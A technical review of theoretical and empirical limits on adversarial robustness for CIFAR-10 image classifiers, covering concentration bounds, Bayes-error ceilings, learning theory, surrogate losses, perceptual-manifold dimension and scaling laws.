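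| Budget | Share of test images in the error region | Share after expansion by the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.72% | 8.13% |
| 4/255 | 6.05% | 13.66% |
| 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, concentration alone does not rule out a classifier with about 6% natural error and 82% robust accuracy. For a larger error region chosen to match the natural error of Mądry's network, the share rose from 14.22% to 29.21%. That network's robust error was 52.96%, so concentration could explain at most part of that error.

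These figures can only overstate how severe the limit is, since a better search might find a region that grows less. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found such a region using half-spaces, which contain all the images on one side of a flat cut. This raised the estimate of achievable robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%.

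Half-spaces work well because photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. A classifier might, for example, be wrong on the brightest 5% of images. An attacker with a budget of 8 steps can raise an image's average brightness by at most 8, which causes new errors only on images already close to the cutoff. If average brightness were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 40 steps, the error region would grow from 5% to 7.4%. On Gilmer and colleagues' sphere, the data vary equally little in every direction, so no half-space limits the growth this well. They had seen the same difference on MNIST, where a half-space containing 1% of the digits was at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the data, while an ordinary network's errors were at an average distance of 1.3.

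The best robust network fails on about 25% of attacked images, while concentration accounts for failures on less than 7%, and most of that is the natural error the calculation assumes. Nobody has trained a classifier whose errors form such a half-space, and Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that this might be infeasible. But the estimates are enough to reject concentration as the main obstacle.

The leaderboard results also contradict the pattern on the spheres. An ordinary WRN-28-10 has 5.2% natural error and no robust accuracy, while Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 has 6.3% natural error and 73.71% robust accuracy. Adversarial training moved the errors farther from the images without reducing the error rate, which would have been impossible if ordinary networks had already been near the geometric bound.

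The estimates do not rule out a further limit on benchmark accuracy that comes from overlap between classes. They count an attack as successful only if the network's answer is wrong for the altered image itself, and they assume that every image has one true label. Benchmarks instead require the network to give the altered image the original's label. The two rules agree unless some allowed perturbations change what an image shows, in which case the further limit applies.

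### When accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) constructs learning problems in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives an exact solution to a Gaussian problem that shows how such a conflict arises.

Suppose each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature averages 1.5 times the label, each weak feature averages 0.03 times the label, and all have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the weak features together are more informative than the strong one. The attacker can change every feature by 0.06.

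For problems of this kind, Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the best attack moves every example in a class by the same amount towards the other class, and that the best defence is a linear classifier. Here the attack changes the average of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, so the feature points to the wrong label. A robust classifier must therefore ignore the weak features.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
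|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack, using all the features | 99.96% | 2% |
| Best under attack, using only the strong feature | 93.3% | 92.5% |

Robustness lowers clean accuracy by 6.7 points in this problem, however much data or computation is available. More generally, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the best classifier for one attack budget may not be the best for another.

Clean and robust accuracy conflict only because the attack can make examples of one class resemble those of the other. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example have the same distribution as those of an untouched −1 example, so they would mislead even someone with perfect knowledge of the problem. Mahloujifar and colleagues make the related point that the result of Tsipras and colleagues depends on requiring attacked examples to keep their original labels. If a rule labels every image correctly and no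 allowed perturbation changes its answer, it has perfect clean and robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10, a conflict between the best possible accuracies would therefore require classes that overlap within the perturbation budget.

Networks show a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy when researchers vary a single setting, such as the weight β in TRADES. But across different training methods, both have risen together. The original TRADES network has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, and the transformer of Wu and colleagues has 95.76% and 74.97%. The older network was far from any unavoidable trade-off, and the construction of Tsipras and colleagues does not show how close the newer one is.

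The construction also reveals little about the maximum robust accuracy. In the Gaussian example, that maximum is 92.5% and depends entirely on the strong feature. Finding the maximum for photographs would require a way to calculate the least possible robust error from data.

### The least possible error from optimal transport

Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack by pairing examples from two classes. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are so close that an attacker can turn both into the same picture. A classifier gives that picture one answer, so it must fail on at least one of the two. Under ℓ∞, this happens when no colour value differs between the two images by more than twice the attacker's budget, because the attacker can then change either image into the one halfway between them. For a budget of 8/255, the largest such difference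 is 16/255.

Suppose there are 100 cat images and 100 dog images, and at most ten such pairs can be formed without using any image twice. Every classifier then makes at least ten errors on the 200 images, a robust error of at least 5%. A classical theorem about matchings shows that some classifier makes exactly ten.

For continuous distributions, the same calculation becomes a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Moving probability from a cat to a dog costs 0 if the attacker can make them identical and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest total cost, then

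least possible robust error = (1 − C) / 2

In the example, ten of the 100 cats move at zero cost, so C is 0.9 and the least error is again 5%. The formula holds for two equally common classes. Other researchers have since extended the method to more classes, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) also covers losses such as cross-entropy, which networks are trained to minimise.

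When Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to images, the gap between the lowest possible error and the error of trained networks widened as the attack budget grew, most on CIFAR-10. According to Prescott and colleagues, the bound is close to zero for ℓ∞ attacks, so it is uninformative. The method has not given a reason why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 should stop near 75%.

### The ceiling of 67.49%

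Zhang and Sun (2024) make the most specific claim of a ceiling in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They start from Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can reach, which is above zero when the same input can carry different labels. If a blurred photograph shows a cat with probability 70% and a dog with probability 30%, even the best possible classifier is wrong about it 30% of the time.

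Zhang and Sun argue that robustness makes this worse because it extends each image's label to every point within the attack budget. Near the boundary between two classes, some points then receive both labels. Zhang and Sun represent this by blurring the distribution, spreading each image's probability evenly over its allowed perturbations. They prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. In two artificial problems with two-dimensional inputs, it raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% and from 5.39% to 9.66%.

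The Bayes error of the blurred distribution is a valid lower limit on robust error. Blurring is equivalent to perturbing inputs at random, and a worst-case attacker does at least as much damage as random perturbation.

A second step adds the images too close to the boundary between classes to be safe. The formula gave a ceiling of 85.72% on the first artificial problem, where a trained network reached a certified accuracy of 84.24%. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which a proof rules out every successful attack. For CIFAR-10, the ceiling was 67.49%. The best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which Zhang and Sun took as support for their ceiling.

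The CIFAR-10 ceiling is for a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. A network's robust accuracy at 2/255 is at least as high as at 8/255, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. The best networks score between 73.7% and 75.3% at 8/255, which is more than six points above the ceiling for 2/255.

The ceiling is supposed to apply to every classifier, certified or not, so it could be correct only if AutoAttack had greatly overestimated the robustness of these networks. On at least 6% of the test images, AutoAttack would have to have missed every successful perturbation within 8/255, even though one existed within 2/255. Attacks do miss some perturbations, but a failure this large is very unlikely.

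The second step of the calculation also contains a mistake, which a simple example reveals. Suppose every cat image has a brightness of 100, every dog image has a brightness of 120, and the attacker can change brightness by 8. A classifier with its threshold at 110 is never wrong, because attacked cats reach at most 108 and attacked dogs at least 112. Zhang and Sun's formula proceeds as follows:

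1. It blurs the cats over the range 92–108 and the dogs over 112–128.
2. To find the unsafe zone, it blurs both again, to 84–116 and 104–136. These ranges overlap between 104 and 116.
3. It counts everything from the first blur that falls in this zone as an error. That includes a quarter of the cats (104–108) and a quarter of the dogs (112–116).

The formula therefore gives a ceiling of 75%, when the true ceiling is 100%. Blurring twice effectively gives the attacker a larger budget than the stated one.

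The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on an estimate of how probable each possible image is. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a bump of probability around every training image and adds up the bumps. The width of the bumps largely determines the figure. If they are narrow enough, bumps from different classes never overlap and the formula gives a ceiling of 100%. If they are very wide, the classes merge and no classifier can do much better than guessing. Zhang and Sun do not report the width they used for CIFAR-10 or explain how they did the calculation in 3,072 dimensions. For two-dimensional data, they blurred the density on a grid, but a grid with only ten points along each of 3,072 axes would have 10^3072 points.

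Their estimate of ordinary Bayes error, between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (a set of clothing images), also looks too high. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has an error of 0.5%, and Bayes error cannot be higher than the error of any classifier. A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), defends the idea that labels are uncertain by noting that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. But a good classifier can reliably predict the label of an image that annotators disagree about. The follow-up acknowledges that the true label probabilities can be hard to obtain.

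Part of the confusion comes from two definitions of robustness in the original paper. The usual one requires a network to label an image correctly and give the same answer for all its allowed perturbations. The stricter one also requires the network to label correctly every real image that might occur within the perturbation budget, even if that image has a different label. Suppose identical copies of a picture are labeled "cat" 99 times in 100 and "dog" once. A classifier that answers "cat" fails on 1% of the copies under the usual definition but on all of them under the stricter one, because its answer is wrong for the copies labeled "dog".

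Zhang and Sun prove that under the stricter definition, the unavoidable error is at least the share of images with any uncertainty in their labels. That share can be very large even when the uncertainty is slight. On their first artificial problem, certified accuracy fell from 84.24% to almost zero when they switched to the stricter definition and tested enough neighbouring points. The 67.49% figure uses the usual definition, so it can be compared with leaderboard scores, but the theorem about uncertain labels does not support it.

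The follow-up also considers a milder requirement that allows up to 10% of random perturbations to change a network's answer. At 2/255, this raises the calculated CIFAR-10 ceiling almost to the ceiling for clean accuracy. A trained network reached 90.63%, within about 0.2 points of the calculated ceiling, so random perturbations of this size cause few errors.

### What separation between classes proves

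Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between CIFAR-10 images. The closest two training images with different labels are about 0.21 apart under ℓ∞, so at least one colour value differs by about 54 steps. An attacker can make two images identical only if they are within 0.063, or 16 steps, and no two training images with different labels are nearly that close.

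A nearest-neighbour classifier that stores these images is robust on all of them. An attacked training image is at most 8 steps from its original and at least 46 steps from every image with a different label, so its nearest neighbour always has the correct label. This rules out the simplest argument that robustness on CIFAR-10 is impossible, which is that images with different labels lie within an attack's reach of each other.

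A large distance between differently labelled photographs in a dataset does not prove that a robust classifier exists for new photographs. In the Gaussian problem with 10,000 weak features, two examples with different labels typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while the attacker can change each feature by only 0.06. No sample of practical size would contain two differently labelled examples close enough for the attacker to confuse. A classifier that stored the sample would therefore be perfectly robust on it, but no classifier can have a robust error below 7.5% on new examples. In high dimensions, even classes that overlap heavily produce samples whose points are far apart. The same problem affects optimal-transport bounds calculated from a sample, so a bound near zero is weaker evidence than it appears.

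Even if a robust classifier for new photographs does exist, training may not find it, as in the artificial task of Bubeck and colleagues.

Overlap matters for CIFAR-10 only if attacks within 8/255 can remove or disguise what an image shows. A fairly direct way to test this is to show people the attacked images that networks get wrong and ask what they see. Distances between stored images can't answer the question, and density estimates in 3,072 dimensions are too unreliable.

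## The view that adversarial training optimises the wrong thing

Adversarial training might optimise the wrong objective and so miss a much more robust CIFAR-10 classifier, even if one exists and current data and networks are sufficient to learn it. Critics object to the restriction to a single network, to the quantity the attacker maximises, and to what training leaves unchanged in images far from any photograph.

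### When no rule that picks one classifier can succeed

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, start from a class, a fixed set of classifiers such as all the networks that one architecture can represent. A proper learning rule always returns a member of the class, while an improper rule may return something else, such as a majority vote among several members. Adversarial training is proper because it searches the class for the member with the lowest robust training error. Weight averaging is also proper because it returns one network of the same architecture.

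Proper rules, which always choose a member of a given class, are enough for ordinary accuracy. If the class has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how rich the class is), choosing the member with the fewest training errors works once there are enough examples. Montasser and colleagues proved that this can fail for robust accuracy even when the VC dimension is 1.

In one example of their construction, 300 images all have the true label +1 and lie so far apart that their allowed perturbations never overlap. Each classifier in the class answers +1 everywhere except at 100 flaws, each of which is a perturbed version of a different image that the classifier labels −1. Every choice of 100 images from the 300 has its own classifier, and no two classifiers share a flaw. The VC dimension is therefore only 1, because the class cannot give any two points all four possible pairs of labels. That would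 require one classifier that labels both points −1 and another that labels just one of them −1, and those two classifiers would share a flaw.

Only 200 of the 300 images ever occur, and the learner does not know which. One classifier is perfectly robust, because its flaws all lie on the 100 images that never occur. If the learner sees 100 different images, a proper rule can avoid placing flaws on them, but it must then place all 100 flaws among the other 200 images, half of which occur. On average, 50 of the flaws fall on images that occur, so the robust error is 25%. The learner cannot use the clean images to identify the robust classifier, because every classifier labels them correctly.

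A proper rule could solve this particular problem with enough examples. Montasser and colleagues therefore combined infinitely many such problems, one for each sample size, into a single class that still has a VC dimension of 1. However many examples a proper rule receives, it fails on some distribution.

An improper rule can solve the 300-image problem by taking the majority vote of any three members of the class. No two members share a flaw, so at most one of the three is wrong at any point, and the vote is always +1. The result is perfectly robust, but it is outside the class because every member of the class has 100 flaws.

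Montasser and colleagues proved that voting works for every class with a finite VC dimension. Their learner finds robust classifiers for many small subsets of the training data and combines them by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the examples still causing errors. The learner was impractical, and the number of examples it needed could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

Two papers from 2026 removed the exponential growth. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, draws random resamples of the training set, finds the classifier in the class with the lowest robust error on each, and takes a majority vote of these classifiers. The number of examples then grows only in proportion to the VC dimension. An attack on the vote has to fool half of the classifiers with the same perturbation, and although each classifier may have some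 perturbation that fools it, any one perturbation fools only a small share of them. The number of classifiers required can still be exponential in the worst case, but it is much smaller for many natural classes.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reached the same rate by keeping each training example with probability one half, and also covered problems in which no member of the hypothesis class is perfectly robust. Their rate matches the best possible for ordinary learning, so requiring robustness does not worsen the rate when the guarantee must hold for every distribution.

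This is compatible with the result of Schmidt and colleagues that robustness needs more data, because their result concerns a specific distribution rather than the worst case. Linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so a guarantee for every distribution requires thousands of examples with or without an attacker. The Gaussian problem is far easier than the worst case. It took one example for ordinary accuracy and four for robust accuracy, a difference that only shows up in a comparison on that specific distribution.

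The theorem shows that adversarial training can fail for a reason that more data would not fix. Whether it does so on photographs is another matter. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any interesting class of neural networks has such a gap, and later work suggests that the gap depends on unusual classes:

- *Margin regions.* *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a proper rule is enough if the sets of points near the members' decision boundaries also have a finite VC dimension. The paper expects this to hold for most natural classes.
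- *A slightly larger budget.* Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, compare the learner with the best classifier for a slightly larger attack budget. An "almost proper" rule, whose output closely resembles a member of the class, then succeeds with a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension.

The distinction also depends on how one defines the class. A vote among ten networks is improper for the class of single networks, but it is itself a larger network. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting may be another way to add capacity, though they do not prove that the two are equivalent. If voting does add capacity, the theorem partly supports the view that networks are too small.

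The new guarantees are also uninformative for present networks, because a network's VC dimension is typically at least comparable to its number of weights, and the best networks have thousands of times as many weights as CIFAR-10 has training images. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave the design of better adversarial training from these ideas to future work. Ensembles and systems that clean each image with a diffusion model already exist as practical defences, but their robustness is harder to measure.

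### An attacker that maximises the wrong quantity

Classification error is either 0 or 1 for each image, so it has no useful gradient, and training uses a smooth surrogate loss instead. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the network can be trained to minimise a surrogate loss, but the attacker should not maximise one. The surrogate is an upper bound on the error, apart from a constant factor, so lowering it forces the error down, but an attacker who raises it need not cause more errors.

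Suppose an attacker can turn a photograph of a frog into either of two versions. For the first, the network gives "frog" a probability of 11%, one other class 9% and the remaining eight classes 10% each. For the second, it gives "frog" 49% and "truck" 51%. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first version and 0.71 for the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first, which the network classifies correctly, over the second, which it misclassifies. Robey and colleagues also construct a three-class linear classifier for which the best cross-entropy attack fails although a successful perturbation exists.

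The mismatch between maximising cross-entropy and causing misclassification matters only in some cases. With ten classes, a network that assigns the correct class a probability below 10% is certainly wrong, and one that assigns it more than 50% is certainly right. A perfect cross-entropy attack can therefore miss an existing misclassification only if the lowest probability it reaches is between those values. With two classes, it can never miss one. But adversarially trained networks are often unsure even about clean images, so many attacked images probably fall in the 10–50% range.

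Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that the standard objective provides no guarantee of robustness. If training keeps the loss below 0.69 for every allowed perturbation of an image, the correct class always has more than half the probability, so no allowed perturbation can succeed. The guarantee is missing only for images on which training cannot make the loss that low. These include all the images that networks still get wrong under attack, so the objection does apply to the images that matter.

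*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) covers a related weakness in the loss that the network is trained to minimise. A loss is consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the error to its minimum. Many convex losses, including the two-class form of cross-entropy, are consistent in ordinary classification, but no convex loss is consistent under attack.

For example, suppose a cluster of nearly identical images is half cats and half dogs. A convex loss is lowest when the network is exactly undecided about all of them. Tiny variations in the network's output around that point add almost nothing to the loss, but they let an attacker get either answer by changing an image slightly, so the robust error can approach 100%. A network that always answered "cat" would have a robust error of only 50%. The example applies only when the classes overlap within the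 attack budget.

To correct the attacker's aim, Robey and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. As *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) notes, the largest such margin is negative for every correct answer and at least zero for every error, so it never ranks a correct answer above a mistake. The new objective is

minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x + δ\*, y), where δ\* maximises the largest margin within the budget

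The network and the attacker now optimise different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The attack, called BETA, runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The network then trains on that perturbation with ordinary cross-entropy.

Robey and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks. "Best" is the checkpoint chosen by early stopping. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts extra emphasis on misclassified images.

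| Training method | Clean accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA training almost eliminates robust overfitting. With early stopping, however, ten-step BETA beats ten-step PGD by only 0.7 points of robust accuracy and 1.7 points of clean accuracy. The 20-step version gains another point but needs about 180 attack steps per image, compared with ten for PGD. The baseline is also weak, since the PGD-trained network here reaches 46.74% under a ten-step attack, while Rice and colleagues had already reached 53.3% under a PGD attack using a ResNet-18 with early stopping.

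The same experiments indicate how often the attacker's objective matters. On the PGD-trained network, a 40-step PGD attack left 45.91% of images correctly classified, and ten steps of BETA left 43.64%. Maximising cross-entropy therefore missed successful perturbations for at least 2.3% of images on this network, and at least 3.5% on the TRADES network. These failures are real but small compared with a robust error of more than 50%.

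Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the wrong surrogate. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues removed robust overfitting with about 500,000 generated images, without changing the attacker's goal. The surrogate may make overfitting worse when data are scarce. If so, correcting it would matter least for the best networks, which train on tens or hundreds of millions of images. Nobody in this work trained such a network with BETA.

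When used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leaderboard models and ran about five times faster. AutoAttack already includes an attack that targets individual wrong classes, so the surrogate-loss objection applies much more to training than to the published scores.

### The images that a network confidently assigns to a class

A more recent criticism extends beyond the neighbourhood of the training images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which they define as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class a probability above 90%. The manifold for cats, for example, includes images that look like static to a person.

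They sampled this set by gradient ascent, which works much like PGD but without an attack budget. Each run began with random noise, with each colour value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and raised the probability of the class step by step until it exceeded 90%. For CIFAR-10, they collected up to a million samples and measured dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples spread out in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, it equals

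(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the others, the ratio is exactly k. The second measure, 2NN, uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the share of samples for which the second distance is more than μ times the first is μ^(−d), so the two distances become more alike as d rises. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so the large 2NN values are lower bounds.

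| Set of images | Participation ratio | 2NN dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Standard WRN-28-10, 0% robust accuracy | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Network with 43.21% robust accuracy | 1,397 to 3,016, by class | At least 295 to 470 |
| Most robust networks | About 250 | About 150 |

CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 dimensions, so the standard network's confident regions extend in almost every direction. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, these regions have a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gives similar results. Its region for a string of random letters is as high-dimensional as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

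Salvatore and colleagues argue that such regions cause adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all of image space comes close to every photograph. In a simplified model, they treat a region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid. Each of the 3,072 − d missing dimensions adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. This squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional region to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

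If the argument is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions that lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to 73.71%, and found the same trends on ImageNet. None of the networks had been trained to reduce this dimension.

In the most robust networks, some samples began to look like their classes. Peng and colleagues' network, which has 71.07% robust accuracy, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from noise. The participation ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80 respectively, among the lowest measured. Most other samples looked like noise, and the main directions of variation in the robust networks' regions matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

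### Whether robustness requires low dimension

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until their confident regions are about as low-dimensional as the sets of images that people recognise. A correlation does not establish this, because low dimension could be a by-product of adversarial training. A network that learns to ignore small changes around photographs may also need larger, more organised changes before it classifies noise as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues propose training networks to have low-dimensional regions but did not try it. Doing so and checking whether robust accuracy rises could separate the two explanations.

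The 90% threshold is also a problem because it selects a more extreme set of images for a robust network than for a standard one. Standard networks often assign a probability of 95% or more to their answers on real photographs. Robust networks average only 60–70% on the test images they classify correctly, so the threshold excludes many of these images. Salvatore and colleagues used 80% on ImageNet, but they did not vary the threshold on CIFAR-10.

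Confidence can also change without any change in robustness. Suppose the score for "cat" is 5 higher than each of the other nine scores, which gives "cat" a probability of 94%. Halving all the network's scores reduces this to 58% and removes the image from the cat region. But the network still predicts the same class for every possible image, so its robust accuracy is unchanged.

Multiplying the scores by a very large number has the opposite effect: the network becomes almost certain of every answer, and its ten regions together cover nearly all of image space. At least one region must then contain about a tenth of all possible images, however robust the network is. Robust accuracy therefore does not strictly require low dimension at a fixed confidence level. Matching the threshold to each network's confidence on real photographs would test the hypothesis more fairly.

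The sampling method affects the estimates too. A standard network needs only a tiny change to reach 90% confidence, so its samples are almost the same as the noise they started from. A million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the measured value. The result shows that confident regions pass close to nearly every noise image, but it reveals little about their shape near photographs. For robust networks, gradient ascent moves much farther, and the samples are the points where it stops, which may cover only part of the region. Gradient ascent sometimes needed added noise or momentum to succeed, and it failed altogether for one class of Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

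A different way of measuring dimension reversed the trend. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, cut the 3,072-dimensional image space with random flat slices and searched each slice for an image that the network confidently assigned to a given class. If slices of 50 dimensions are just large enough to contain one, the region of such images has about 3,072 − 50 dimensions. By this measure, networks that were more accurate or more robust to corrupted images had higher-dimensional regions. Both findings can be true, because corruptions such as noise are not worst-case attacks, but they show that lower dimension does not generally indicate a better classifier.

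Distances also raise a problem for the proposed mechanism. An attack within 8/255 can move an image by a squared distance of at most 3. Gradient ascent covered a squared distance of about 600 to reach the lowest-dimensional regions, and only slightly less when it started from photographs. These figures are upper limits on the true distances, but they are roughly 200 times what an attack can cover, and attacks still succeed on about a quarter of images. An attack succeeds if any wrong class scores highest, which can happen at a probability far below 90%. Most of the remaining errors may therefore lie outside the regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured.

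Even if low dimension matters, their results do not show that adversarial training cannot produce it. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250 across networks trained with existing methods, and the lowest values came from those trained with the most data and computation.

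## What scaling laws predict about more data and computation

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks are among those trained with the most data and computation. Researchers use scaling laws to estimate what even more data and computation would achieve. These laws are formulas fitted to many training runs of different sizes, then extended to sizes nobody has tried. Researchers usually measure computation in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations that training requires.

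### A power law in computation

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks, one for each combination of these choices:

- **Loss:** Mądry's or TRADES.
- **Network:** four WideResNets, from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16.
- **Activation:** ReLU or GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU.
- **Attack steps in training:** 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10.
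- **Schedule:** 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with weight averaging.
- **Data:** CIFAR-10 alone, or with a million synthetic images.

They divided the range of computation into 19 intervals, took the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a power law:

accuracy = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

Only the constant depends on the unit of computation. The fit accounts for about three quarters of the variation among these best results (R² = 0.76). With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 75% would take about five billion times as much computation. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that computation alone is an inefficient way to improve robustness.

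The power law greatly underestimated later progress. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14% robust accuracy. The next year, a WRN-94-16 reached 73.71% using roughly 30 times as much computation as the largest of these runs, while the power law would have predicted about 62%. The law did not account for better data, because none of the 320 networks had more than a million synthetic images, all from an older generator. In those runs, extra computation went into larger networks, more attack steps and more passes over the same images.

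One of the 320 runs used the same settings as a network with a published accuracy of 63.58%, but it reached only 59.92%. Debenedetti and colleagues checked their code and settings and could not find the cause. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the 2.8-point gain their power law predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation, so details too small to appear in a paper can affect accuracy more than that increase would.

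In these experiments, robust accuracy varied widely with the choice of loss and with weight averaging when the networks trained without synthetic images. Adding synthetic images made these choices matter less and network size matter more. The TRADES loss and weight averaging may therefore have helped in earlier work partly by compensating for scarce data. The evidence is less clear for averaging than for the loss, because the networks with averaging also trained for four times as long.

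### A law with a floor

A power law that rises without limit must eventually give an accuracy above 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, instead modelled the loss on attacked test images, with a floor that it cannot go below:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited data. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving only E, the irreducible error.

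To fit the formula, they trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Almost every image appeared only once in a run, so D measures the value of new images and not of repetition. The images came from generators with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. FID changes two of the constants:

E′ = E × (1 + FID)^0.16 and B′ = B × (1 + FID)^−0.28

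The other fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. With perfect images (an FID of 0), E′ and B′ equal E and B. With images from the best generator, the floor E′ rises to 0.56. The negative exponent in B′ partly offsets this rise when there are few images, so image quality matters more as the number of images grows. Perfect images would lower the loss by only about 0.01 with 5 million images, but by about 0.05 with 100 million.

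A straight line fitted to the same kind of runs converts loss into robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is typically about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. For the WRN-94-16, which has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images (300 million of them different), the formula gives a loss of 0.695 and an accuracy of 73.7%. Its actual AutoAttack accuracy was 73.71%, about a point better than predicted. The constants also divide up the missing accuracy:

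| Source of the shortfall from 100% | Loss | Points of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.059 | 4.4 |
| Limited number of images | 0.075 | 5.6 |
| Imperfect images | 0.081 | 6.1 |
| The floor that remains with perfect images | 0.480 | 10.2 |

Networks fail on a quarter of attacked images. By this estimate, limits on network size, the number of training images and the quality of those images each account for about five percentage points of that failure rate, and the largest share would remain even with unlimited resources.

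### More robustness from the same budget

Bartoldson and colleagues found that the cost of training a WideResNet is very close to

FLOPs = 7,822 × N × D

For language models, the corresponding number is about 6. Adversarial training takes more computation partly because of the attack. Each of the attack's ten steps requires a forward pass and a backward pass to get the gradient. Including the weight update, one training step takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with three in ordinary training. The rest of the difference comes from the architecture, since a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image. Training 316 million weights on 100 million images, the largest combination in the grid, takes about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs.

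Together, the compute rule and the loss formula give the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between network size and number of images. A network that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough images, while one that is too small cannot make full use of them. With good images, the number of weights N and the number of images D should grow at about the same rate, so a tenfold budget calls for roughly three times as many of each. With the worst generator, most of any extra budget should go into a larger network, because more bad images add little.

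The previous recipe was far from this balance. A WRN-70-16 with 267 million weights had reached 70.69% after training on the equivalent of 100 million images. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights on more than three times as many images, and it reached 71.59%. The smaller network also takes less than a third as much computation to run. Another of their networks reached 71.7% after training only on generated images, although the generators had been trained on CIFAR-10.

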